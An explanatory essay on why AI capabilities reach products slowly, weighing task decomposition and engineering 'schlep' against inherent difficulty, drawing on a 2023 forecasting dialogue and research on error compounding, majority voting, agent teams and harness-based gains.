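# Why capable AI models take long to become products: decomposition and tinkering versus inherent difficulty

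## The gap between capable models and working products, and two explanations of it

AI models often show a skill in tests long before any product uses it. A language model may summarise one page of a statute very well in a researcher's demonstration, but lawyers may wait years for a tool that summarises whole statutes well enough to rely on. Anyone forecasting when AI will change the economy needs to know how long such delays last and what causes them.

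There are two main explanations for the delay between a capable model and a working product. The first is that models already have most of the ability they need, but people take time to split work into manageable steps and engineer a system around the model. The second is that real work is hard and messy, and the delay reflects how much ability models still lack.

### How forecasters met the problem

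In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research and forecasting, asked why deep learning had produced so little economic value. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the method behind language models. The contributor had been impressed by a run of systems that began with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, and was sure that such general abilities must be worth a great deal of money. Yet there was still no good tool for summarising papers, books and laws on demand, no photo editor full of AI tools, no widely available self-driving car and no clearly better web search, all of which the contributor had expected.

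Some replies denied the premise. One said that smartphones already used deep learning to recognise the owner's face, transcribe speech, translate text and choose which videos and advertisements to show. Few customers notice such improvements because they are made to products people already use. Another reader objected that much of the list was marketing, and that deep learning played only a small part in photography, recommendations and spam filtering.

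Other commenters accepted the premise and disagreed about the reason. Some blamed the work of turning research into a product. One pointed out that LessWrong's own user profiles had lacked an obvious feature for a couple of years, though it would take perhaps a day to build and a week to review, because the small team always had something more pressing to do. A tool that summarises research reports is a much bigger project, and the people able to build one were mostly busy with the next piece of research. Others blamed the models, which fail unpredictably. One commenter remarked that a refrigerator that works 90% of the time is useless. Commenters also cited running costs, scarce chips, scarce programmers and companies' fear of bad publicity, all of which can hold up a product however good the model is.

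By late 2023 the public had ChatGPT, and attention had moved to how far off the really large effects were. Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, in *AI Timelines* (2023), set out a three-hour written dialogue between three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on such forecasts. They were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation; Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Oliver Habryka invited them and moderated. The main question was when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. It served as a test for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo's median answer was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. (Cotra and Erdil have both shortened theirs since.)

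The question is about when systems *could* do the jobs, so the date depends on how long engineers take to get a system working, regardless of how long employers then take to buy it.

In the dialogue, Cotra was disappointed by the products of 2023, which she said were about what she had naively pictured for 2021. She blamed the delay on the fact that "reality has a lot of detail" and that making things work is painful. She also suspected, and gave some weight to the idea, that Kokotajlo was predicting things were a few years away because he could see how someone would do them, which she thought was a poor guide to what happens in practice.

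Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would pursue the fastest route to advanced AI with gusto, and he now thought that assumption wrong, but he believed the mistake made a difference of only a few years. Another participant noted that impressive laboratory results had translated poorly into economic value, and found it plausible that a great deal more training still lay between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a system that could do an engineer's job. Kokotajlo rejected the inference. He answered that the shortage of products showed that products need "a lot of schlep and time", not that the systems were incapable. Whether the participants took the shortage as evidence about the models depended on what they thought was causing it.

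Cotra also described the view of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who did not take part. She said he had put more weight than she did on the idea that transformative AI would be language models plus "a lot of decomposition and tinkering", and more weight than either she or Kokotajlo did on things being hard and annoying and taking a long time. By her account, these views left him with dates similar to hers in 2020 and perhaps a little later than hers by 2023. Her passing remark is limited evidence of what Christiano thought, but it is useful because it attributes both explanations to one person.

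### Decomposition, tinkering and schlep

*Decomposition* means splitting a large task into smaller steps that a model can do, then combining the results. To summarise a 400-page statute, a program might cut the text into sections, have the model summarise each one, and then have it summarise those summaries.

*Tinkering* is trial-and-error engineering on and around a model until a system works. The first version of the statute tool will probably make mistakes. It may ignore the definitions on the opening pages and misread everything after them, or cite a section that does not exist. An engineer rewrites the instructions, gives the model a way to look up defined terms, adds a step that checks every citation against the text, and tries again. Tinkering can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of well-chosen examples. It does not include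 training a new, larger model from scratch, although the line between the two is not always clear, since heavy fine-tuning can give a model abilities it did not visibly have before.

*Schlep*, from the Yiddish for hauling something heavy, is the word that Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper used in 2023 in their newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, for the tedious work that turns a language model into a usable system. They listed:

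- writing prompts that draw better answers out of the model;
- adding fact-checking steps to catch invented claims;
- collecting specialised data and fine-tuning on it;
- connecting the model to tools such as web search;
- ordinary software engineering to package the result.

Cotra and Piper contrasted schlep with *scale*, by which they meant training larger models on more data with more computing power. Most of the items are tinkering, but the last involves more than that. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, used the same basic technology as ChatGPT and was open to anyone who made an account, but its page was full of technical settings and mostly researchers used it. ChatGPT hid the settings behind a simple chat window and had 100 million users within about two months. Cotra and Piper compared the model to an engine and the finished system to a car, which needs an engine but also takes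 a good deal of other work to build.

### Why the two views pull dates in opposite directions

The wait for a working system has two parts. Somebody must first train a model that is good enough, and engineers must then get a system built on it to work. (In practice the two overlap, but it helps to keep them apart.)

A forecaster who trusts decomposition and tinkering thinks a less capable model will do. If engineers can cut the job into small steps and catch the errors, a model that could never do the whole job in one go may be good enough, and it may exist already or arrive soon. This forecaster therefore predicts an earlier date for the product than a forecaster who thinks everything is hard and slow.

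Someone who believes both explanations can end up with a forecast in the middle. Suppose a forecaster expects to wait ten years for a good enough model and two more for the engineering. She then becomes convinced that a much weaker model would do, which cuts the first wait to four years, but that engineering around a weak model is miserable work, which raises the second to eight. Her total is still twelve years, but she now expects the necessary model early, followed by a long stretch in which people struggle to make use of it. Cotra attributed roughly this combination of views to Christiano, although the figures here are only an illustration.

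The participants in the dialogue were closer on this than their median forecasts suggest. Cotra agreed with Kokotajlo that language models plus tinkering had become the default path to transformative AI, but she expected it to need larger models and more tinkering than he did.

### Two readings of inherent difficulty

The view that delay comes from the work itself covers two claims, and they have different consequences.

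One explanation is that the model lacks a skill that the work needs and that no engineering around it can supply. For example, a clause on page 12 of the statute may change the meaning of a clause on page 300, and the model may miss the connection. Cutting the text into sections makes this worse, because the two clauses then never appear together. The model lacks nothing essential if an engineer can solve the problem with an index of cross-references. But if no index would list the connection, and only a reader who understood the whole statute would notice it, the tool will not work until there is a better model.

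A reader made an argument of this type in the comments under *AI Timelines*. The reader wrote that language models had no proper long-term memory and no way to do exploratory work, in which one tries something, learns from the result and changes course. The reader thought existing workarounds, such as letting the model search a store of saved notes or prompting it many times in a row, were too rigid for a software project that takes a skilled person a week. Kokotajlo replied that these workarounds might be good enough after a few years of tinkering and experiment. Both agreed that the models of 2023 were weak in these respects, but they disagreed about whether engineering could compensate.

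The other claim is that the engineering is slow because reality is detailed. On this view, the model can do every step, but engineers still have to handle many practical problems around it. Some statutes exist only as poor scans, amendments sit in separate acts, and section numbers change when a legislature revises the law. Each problem has a straightforward fix, but engineers find the problems one at a time, often only after a user complains. Cotra's remark about detail is an example of this claim. The dialogue's dispute over Hofstadter's law, the saying that things take longer than expected even when one allows for that, was partly about how much time a forecaster should add for such detail.

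Only the claim about missing skills contradicts the tinkering view. Its supporters believe that present models, or models not much better, will do the work once engineers have built the right system around them. They are wrong if the models lack a necessary skill that engineering cannot replace. If the engineering just takes a long time, they are still right that it will work, though they may have expected it too soon.

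Erdil came closest to the claim about missing skills, but his view was mixed. In the future he considered typical, AI systems ten years on would be very good at some things but would still fail in bizarre ways and be incompetent in whole areas. AI companies would then resemble the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative for the economy. When asked what would finally close the gap, he mentioned better hardware, better algorithms, and a "boring process of engineering" that gradually removes the faults.

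### What each explanation implies

On the tinkering view, products should keep getting better for years even if models stop improving. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper expected that language models would probably still bring major economic change over the following decade even if nobody trained a larger model than GPT-4. Kokotajlo was willing to bet that if AI progress stopped in 2023 and people only kept building applications, AI would produce orders of magnitude more economic value in 2030 than it did at the time. After a sceptical reply, he conceded that a hundredfold increase was more like the upper limit.

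If models stopped improving, someone who thinks the details take a long time to work out should expect the same improvement in products, but over a longer period. Someone who thinks models lack necessary skills should expect some growth too, but only until engineers have worked through the jobs that present models can manage. Since all sides expect some new products, the useful evidence would be which ones appear. Nobody has been able to observe this, because models have kept improving. The nearest substitute is to hold one model fixed and see how much more engineers get out of it over time.

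A better model would also help in different ways under the two explanations. If tinkering is what counts, a better model can take larger steps, so the task needs less splitting, and it may also benefit more from whatever engineers add to it. Cotra and Piper expected this second effect to be strong, reasoning that a scratchpad helps a brilliant mathematician more than it helps a six-year-old. If the obstacle is a missing skill, a better model will help little unless it has that skill. If it does, a product may suddenly work after years of failed engineering.

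If the obstacle is slow, detailed engineering, a better model should help only modestly, because the poor scans and scattered amendments will still be there. The large exception is a model that can do the engineering itself. Kokotajlo expected this, arguing that by the time AI could do the work of a remote engineer, it could also take over much of the schlep. If he is right, slow engineering will delay AI products for years but delay transformative AI only a little.

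The two explanations differ on what a laboratory demonstration implies about future products. On the tinkering view, a demonstration is an early look at a product, and the delay between them is the time engineering takes. Specialists should also be able to assemble a rough version of a valuable system before anyone can sell it, and if they try hard and fail, that counts against the view. Kokotajlo added that AI laboratories should have working AI engineers well before the rest of the economy does, since a tool for a company's own staff needs less polish than one for the general public. If the difficulty is that details are slow to work out, the same events should happen in the same order, but further apart. If the model lacks necessary skills, a demonstration may show only that it can do the part of a job that fits into a test, and a product may not follow until a different model arrives.

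## Splitting a task into steps that a model can do

Decomposition usually has four stages. A person or a program divides the task, a model solves each part, something checks the results, and a final step combines them. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 2,000 supplier contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice. A program sends the model one contract at a time and asks it to copy and classify any clause about prices. Ordinary software checks that each copied clause appears in the contract, and the program collects the answers in a table. The model never has to read 2,000 contracts at once, and a lawyer who doubts one line of the table can look up the clause behind it.

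Unlike many other jobs, this one is easy to split up because the contracts are separate and anyone can see in advance how to divide the work.

### From factored cognition to teams of agents

Paul Christiano wrote posts in 2015 and 2016 about models solving harder problems by reasoning in steps and splitting tasks, before any language model could do this well (Christiano 2023, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*). His main interest was safety. People can understand and check small steps more easily than one large model that has learned to produce good results by unknown means.

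Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied task decomposition under the name *factored cognition*. Its researchers wanted to know whether many workers, each seeing only a small piece of a problem, could together solve it when none of them could alone. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), they combined decomposition with tinkering. They applied language models to questions about scientific papers, looked for the step where a program went wrong, and then split or improved that step.

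In these early programs, a person usually chose the steps. Developers have since built agents, which are language models run in a loop so that they can act, see the result and act again. In a common design, one agent divides the task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. The model then has to decide how to divide the task as well as do the parts.

### How errors add up over many steps

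Splitting a task makes each step easier, but it also creates more places to fail. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and mistakes are never corrected. It then gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

The same formula gives the longest chain that succeeds with a chosen probability *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A model that succeeds at 99% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, and one that succeeds at 99.9% has an even chance of completing about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests made of short questions can hide progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on such a test but makes the chain ten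 times as long.

Decomposition also allows a simple form of error correction, in which the system tries each step several times and takes the majority answer. If each try is right with probability *p*, the majority of three independent tries is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 99%, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time, which raises the chance of completing the 100-step chain correctly from 37% to about 97%.

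Voting on the whole task would not achieve this. Each complete attempt succeeds only 37% of the time, so at least two out of three would be right about 30% of the time. Voting helps when the model is usually right, and splitting the task can produce steps that the model usually gets right.

The calculation assumes that the three tries fail independently. If the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, all three tries will contain the same mistake. The table shows how much this matters for a model that is right 99% of the time on a single try. In the third row, the model gets one step in a thousand wrong on every try, and its other errors are independent.

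| Method | Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 99% | 37% | 69 |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% | about 2,300 |
| Vote of three, a tenth of errors shared | 99.88% | 88% | about 560 |
| Vote of three, all errors shared | 99% | 37% | 69 |

Extra votes cannot fix the shared errors. In the third row, even a thousand tries per step would leave the chain at about 90%.

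### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested the limits of voting on single steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Earlier researchers had given leading models the whole puzzle and found that they could usually solve it with up to five or six disks, but that their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

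Meyerson's team used a separate call for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

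Such a small lead was enough because the error rate falls exponentially as the lead grows. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ), where *p* is the chance that a single vote is right. The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so a lead of two votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per step, and a run of a million steps would probably fail somewhere. A lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

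The model still sometimes repeated an error on the same step. Before the full run, the team tried the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got none wrong both times. Over the full million, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed for that step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The team reduced such errors by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were signs of confused reasoning. An engineer testing a commercial system on a sample of cases could easily miss the same kind of rare, repeated failure.

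The experiment is strong evidence that engineering can make a weak model reliable over a very long task. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can find the steps themselves, because the researchers supplied them. The model was given a strategy of moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had involved another disk, and otherwise making the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure error rates and choose the cheapest suitable model before the full run.

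Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They distinguished *insight*, finding a plan, from *execution*, following it, and said they had tested execution. In a smaller experiment, they had models propose ways to split a multiplication problem and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The models found the split themselves, but long multiplication has well-known steps.

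### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also supplied the plan, but they let the model work through it in one continuous conversation. They gave it a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

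The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models performed better in long conversations, but they too made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*.

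For work of this kind, *pⁿ* is too optimistic because *p* falls as the task goes on. It may be too pessimistic for work in which a system can notice and repair its mistakes. The effect probably also occurs outside the laboratory task. The researchers read annotated records of failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked similar. These percentages are rough because the failures were judged by hand.

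Decomposition can help here by controlling what the model sees. When the researchers showed the model only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer. Meyerson's system started every step with a fresh call, so confused reasoning in one step could not carry over to the next. This works because the position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next step. The same is true of a running total, but usually not of a half-finished legal argument.

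Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only slightly, even when the extra attempts used as much text as step-by-step reasoning would have. This was probably because the attempts shared mistakes. In each one, the model was still trying to do several operations at once without writing down its working.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Outside such experiments, people may not know in advance how best to split a task. The parts may also depend on one another, or one part may need information that isn't passed on from another. Recent comparisons of single agents with teams of agents on less artificial work show each of these problems.

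Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. Teams did best on financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded on 34.9% of tasks and a team with a coordinator on 63.1%. The single agent tended to search one source after another and ran out of room before it had covered enough. Several agents could search different sources at once, and what one found did not much affect where the others should look.

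Planning tasks in the game Minecraft gave the opposite result. A single agent succeeded on 56.8% of them, while teams succeeded on 17.0% to 34.6%, depending on their design. In one task, crafting a wall from blocks of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third did the crafting. The coordinator had divided a job that did not need dividing, and the agents used much of their budget on messages.

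The way in which a team checks and combines its results matters too. On a web research test, agents that worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, did 35% worse than a single agent. Agents that discussed their findings did 9% better. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bug reports, every team design did somewhat worse than a single agent, by between 2% and 15%. (These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, and the software runs used only 20 problems each, so the smaller differences mean little.)

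*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why splitting a task can lose information. Let *C* be everything a single agent can see, *M* the messages that agents write from it, and *Y* the correct answer. Since the agents produce *M* from *C* alone, *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does (*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)). A single agent that made perfect use of *C* would therefore never do worse than agents that work from the messages.

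Models do not make perfect use of long texts, so splitting a text among several agents can help. A model that overlooks a detail in 500 pages may find it in five. The split is worthwhile only if the agents lose less information in their messages to each other than a single agent would overlook in the full text.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, such as finding a person, then that person's employer, then the city where the employer has its headquarters. They gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the units of text in which a model writes its reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% across models and tests, agents working in sequence averaged 37.6%, and agents working on separate parts in parallel averaged 34.2%. With 100 tokens, the sequential team led the single agent by 36.4% to 29.0%, but neither had enough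 tokens to reason usefully. At every higher limit, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

The equal allowance matters because a team usually generates much more text than one agent. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies of teams and found 123 comparisons that showed a team beating a single agent's one attempt and also reported results for a single agent given several tries. In 53 of them, the team had no advantage over the agent given several tries. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate between five agents reached 71.5%, but a simple vote over five separate answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%.

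Every debater receives the whole question, so debate is not quite decomposition, and these results are stronger evidence against the claim that agents gain from talking to each other than against splitting up work. Still, a company whose team of agents beats a single agent should check whether the gain comes only from making more attempts.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a test's tasks. Like Tran and Kiela, they used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may coordinate better. But later models are also better at working alone, so the result suggests that teams may help most on tasks that single agents still mostly fail.

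### Readable steps or end-to-end training

In 2023 Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how AI agents would improve. Christiano expected progress to come from combining steps that people can understand, such as reasoning in writing, splitting tasks in simple ways and using ordinary tools. He thought *end-to-end training*, which rewards a model for the outcome of a whole task without prescribing the steps, would make "at most marginal differences" to how well agents worked.

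Habryka replied that splitting tasks for language models improved performance on almost nothing at the time. He said that Auto-GPT, a popular program that had a model set itself sub-tasks, did not work. He distinguished good prompting from true factored cognition, in which one process hands a sub-problem to another and uses the answer. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments and thought this would make a big difference. He also thought models would do more of their planning internally, where people could not read it.

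Another commenter offered a counterexample in Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. It had several components and did worse when its developers removed them. The commenter expected that, for many tasks, someone would build a clumsy but passable system like this before anyone trained a model to do the task well end to end. Habryka agreed that Voyager was a good example but suspected that OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with training.

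Christiano also made three predictions that later evidence can test:

- The gap between a model's immediate answers and what it can do with written reasoning, tools and decomposition would continue to grow.
- There was a 50% chance that decomposition in which each part sees only some of the context would obviously help, by about as much as written reasoning does.
- Models trained end to end would still use steps that looked understandable to people.

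Since then AI companies have built *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as a correct final answer. This is close to what Habryka expected, because nobody has to write out the right steps for the model to copy.

In the addition task, Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which is about one error in 10,000 steps under the simple formula.

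The DeepSeek comparison changes two things at once, because R1 had extra training and also wrote out its working. Models without the extra training improve as well when they write out their working. The self-conditioning experiment separates the two a little better. Ordinary models still became less accurate after seeing their own errors when the researchers prompted them to reason in steps. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. (The software removed those models' earlier reasoning from view between turns, which may explain part of the difference.)

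Habryka has so far been more right about the value of end-to-end training. Christiano was right that written reasoning would increasingly outperform immediate answers, and reasoning models still write in steps that a person can follow, at least on the surface. Habryka was more pessimistic about whether those steps faithfully show how a model reaches its answer. The 50% prediction about splitting up context has not clearly come true. Decomposition helped greatly with the million-step puzzle and financial analysis, but it made planning worse and did little for linked questions. Written reasoning has helped with a much wider range of tasks.

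In 2023, an engineer often had to break a problem into steps before a model could solve it. Reasoning models can now do much of this themselves while keeping track of the rest of the problem, an ability they gained from training. This counts against the stronger form of the decomposition view, that engineers could have got the same results by dividing up work for the older models. The view is more plausible for jobs like the supplier contracts, where people already know the steps and can check each one. A company with such a job may need only a small, cheap model and careful engineering.

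## Building and adjusting the system around a model

OpenAI got from GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to ChatGPT largely by tinkering. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with the kind of text that would surround it on a website. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by fine-tuning it on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions and then rewarding it for answers that people preferred. The later step to ChatGPT was mostly presentation and marketing, according to Planned Obsolescence.

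The comparison is imperfect because the two products ran on closely related but not identical models. ChatGPT's jump in users is also mainly evidence about demand, since a system can become far more popular without getting much better at difficult work.

### What engineers add

The software around a model is its *harness*, also called a scaffold. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and often runs it in a loop. Suppose an engineer is building the tool that searches 2,000 supplier contracts for clauses about prices.

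The easiest thing to change is the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The engineer might add a few solved examples, such as a clause that allows a price rise after 30 days' notice and one that allows it without notice. She might also ask the model to write out its reasoning before classifying a clause.

Tools let the model hand off work that ordinary software does better, such as arithmetic or search, but the model has to learn when to use them. Toolformer, a small research model from 2023, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a question-answering system and a translator. It became much better at maths and factual questions, but not noticeably better at translation, despite having a translator.

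A model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the harness stores it and puts it back into the prompt. In another 2023 experiment, researchers placed about 25 software characters in a simulated town and had a language model rate the importance of each character's memories. The harness retrieved the memories relevant to the current situation, and the model occasionally summarised them. When the researchers gave one character the idea to hold a Valentine's Day party, the characters spread the invitations over two days and arrived together at the right time.

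Automatic checks filter out bad answers. One team fine-tuned a small model on programming solutions that a larger model had written. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the team used all the solutions, and to 38.2% when the team first ran each one and kept only those that worked.

Much of the work in fine-tuning is preparing the data. The usual programs for cleaning web text strip out symbols and formatting, which ruins mathematics. The developers of Minerva, a model for maths and science, wrote a better cleaning procedure and fine-tuned the model on 118 gigabytes of papers with their equations intact. A version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) did better on hard maths tests than the general model with 540 billion.

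Finally, the engineer has to adapt the system to a particular customer. The contracts may be in three databases, some staff may not be allowed to read them, and the company may have its own definition of a price rise. A test built from public documents includes none of this work.

### How much tinkering adds to a fixed model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure many such additions on one scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the computing power needed to train a plain model to the same score as the improved model, divided by the computing power used to train the model that was improved. For example, a model with a calculator that matches a plain model trained with five times as much computing power has a gain of 5.

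They ran no experiments and took the scores from other researchers' papers. Where a small model with an addition beat a large model without it, they put the gain at no less than the ratio of the large model's training computing power to the small model's. In other cases they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power. If *x* times as much computing power adds *a* points to a score, and the addition adds *b* points, the gain is *x* raised to the power *b*/*a*.

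One example concerns verifiers, which are models that rate other models' answers. Training a verifier to judge each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points on a maths test. Using 200 times as much computing power added 20 points on the same test. The step-by-step training was therefore equivalent to using about 8 times as much computing power (200^(8/20)).

The table gives some results reported by Davidson and colleagues. The last two columns show the cost of any extra training relative to the original training, and the cost of running the improved system relative to the plain one.

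| Addition | Where it helped | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | A set of language tests | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | Several tests, including school maths | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Facts, maths and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Looking up similar text | Predicting the next word in one dataset | about 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
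| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Maths word problems | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned papers (Minerva) | Hard maths | over 67 | 10% | unchanged |
| Agent that explores several plans (LATS) | Short programming problems | over 10 | none | 80 times |

Most of these gains are much smaller on other tests. Solved examples helped as much as 26 times the training on one set of tests, but only about as much as twice the training on two others. Looking up similar text made almost no difference on two of the four datasets. InstructGPT's gain was equivalent to over 3,900 times the training when people judged how well it followed instructions, which OpenAI had trained it to do, but it did no better than GPT-3 on many standard language tests. Making a model larger usually improves it at almost everything, while giving it a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A narrow gain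 may still be enough for a product that does one job.

The method can also produce very high, unstable estimates. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler system on a test of linked questions. Ten times the computing power seemed to add 15 points, so the method gives a gain equivalent to about 400 times the computing power. If the tenfold increase had added 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90 times. A high figure can also mean that more training barely helps with the task, so almost any addition produces a large estimated gain. The method does not work for many agents, because a plain model of any size cannot browse the web or run code.

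Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing agents with different designs on the same test, but little such data existed in 2023. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming problems, allows a comparison at a fixed model size. Its developers made six changes, one after another, to how they fine-tuned the model and chose among its answers. Together the changes raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of them lowered it slightly when added. Tinkering often includes such setbacks because nobody knows in advance which changes will help.

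The extra training usually took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training, but Davidson and colleagues did not count engineers' time, which is most of what "schlep" means. They do mention that people labelled 800,000 steps of reasoning for the step-by-step verifier. At five seconds a step, that would take more than 1,100 hours. The gains show that tinkering can help a great deal, but forecasting how long a product will take also requires an estimate of the hours of work.

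Evidence from newer models is more mixed. Kim and colleagues also held the model fixed when they compared agent teams, and found that a more elaborate system could help greatly or do harm, depending on the task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), one researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes building a harness for large software engineering (SWE) projects. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, often skipped large parts of a task, and the researcher largely fixed this with better prompts and a program that coordinated several agents.

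Simple harnesses were not enough for the biggest software projects, but once the harness was good enough, its details mattered little. The researcher ran projects several times with different prompts and settings and found the results "surprisingly invariant". These are one person's impressions and not published scores, but they suggest that an engineer gets most of the benefit from the first harness that works and much less from adjusting it further.

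The same researcher expected better harnesses to bring a moderately large improvement on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, but thought that most of the remaining failures came from real limits in the models. Harnesses seemed to matter most for jobs that would fill at least a third of the text a model can take in at once.

### How long the work stays useful

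Some tinkering becomes unnecessary because developers build it into the next model. In 2022 an engineer had to ask a model to reason step by step, but reasoning models now do it unprompted. Fine-tuning on people's preferences was new research when OpenAI made InstructGPT, but by late 2023 it was standard practice.

Other adjustments only correct the behavior of one model. The researcher at Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5 used too few computing resources and that its successor, Opus 4.6, used too many. An instruction to use more would help Opus 4.5 but probably make Opus 4.6 worse.

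An idea that failed with one model can also work with a newer one. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often gain more from the same addition, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Auto-GPT, the program that had a model set itself sub-tasks, disappointed users in 2023, who complained that it kept doing more research instead of getting on with the task. Developers have since run agents in similar loops for days at a time.

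An engineer therefore has some reason to wait. If a prompt takes three months to perfect and the next model will not need it, that time is wasted. The parts most likely to last are those that do not depend on how any one model behaves, such as a good set of tests, clean data, connections to the customer's databases and a written account of how the customer does things. These are also some of the most tedious parts to produce, and a better model will still need them unless it can produce them itself.

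### Newman's objection

Steve Newman, the reader who argued in 2023 that language models lacked long-term memory and could not do exploratory work, also doubted that schlep explained the shortage of products. He agreed that it might take years to package an AI software engineer and fit it to a company's old and complicated code. But if that were the only obstacle, he reasoned, at least one laboratory should already have shown a model completing a substantial software project, because a laboratory can choose a convenient project, prepare the files and put up with a clumsy interface.

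Newman also asked how schlep could be large enough to explain why AI had achieved so little by 2023, yet small enough that AI systems could replace 99% of remote jobs within four years.

Kokotajlo answered that his claim about existing models was weaker than that. He thought the systems of 2023 could be producing at least ten times as much economic value, but not that they could replace 99% of remote jobs, even with a century of schlep. He compared those systems to the internet in 2000, when the hardware could already have supported some services that later became enormous, but people still had to start companies, test ideas and win over customers. Newman agreed with this narrower claim and dropped the point.

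Kokotajlo and Newman still disagreed about how quickly progress would come. Kokotajlo expected significant progress on memory and exploratory work within one to three years. Newman thought it unlikely that anyone would solve these problems well enough for practical use by 2027. He argued that models had improved quickly because developers had huge amounts of text to train them on, and that there was no similar supply of records showing how people think through a problem over days or weeks. He expected developers to need new techniques, which would take time to find and refine.

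Another commenter defended schlep differently, arguing that much of the work is research needed to get a first prototype running, long before anyone thinks about selling it. There may be no major idea missing, but the current version fails because many small details are still wrong.

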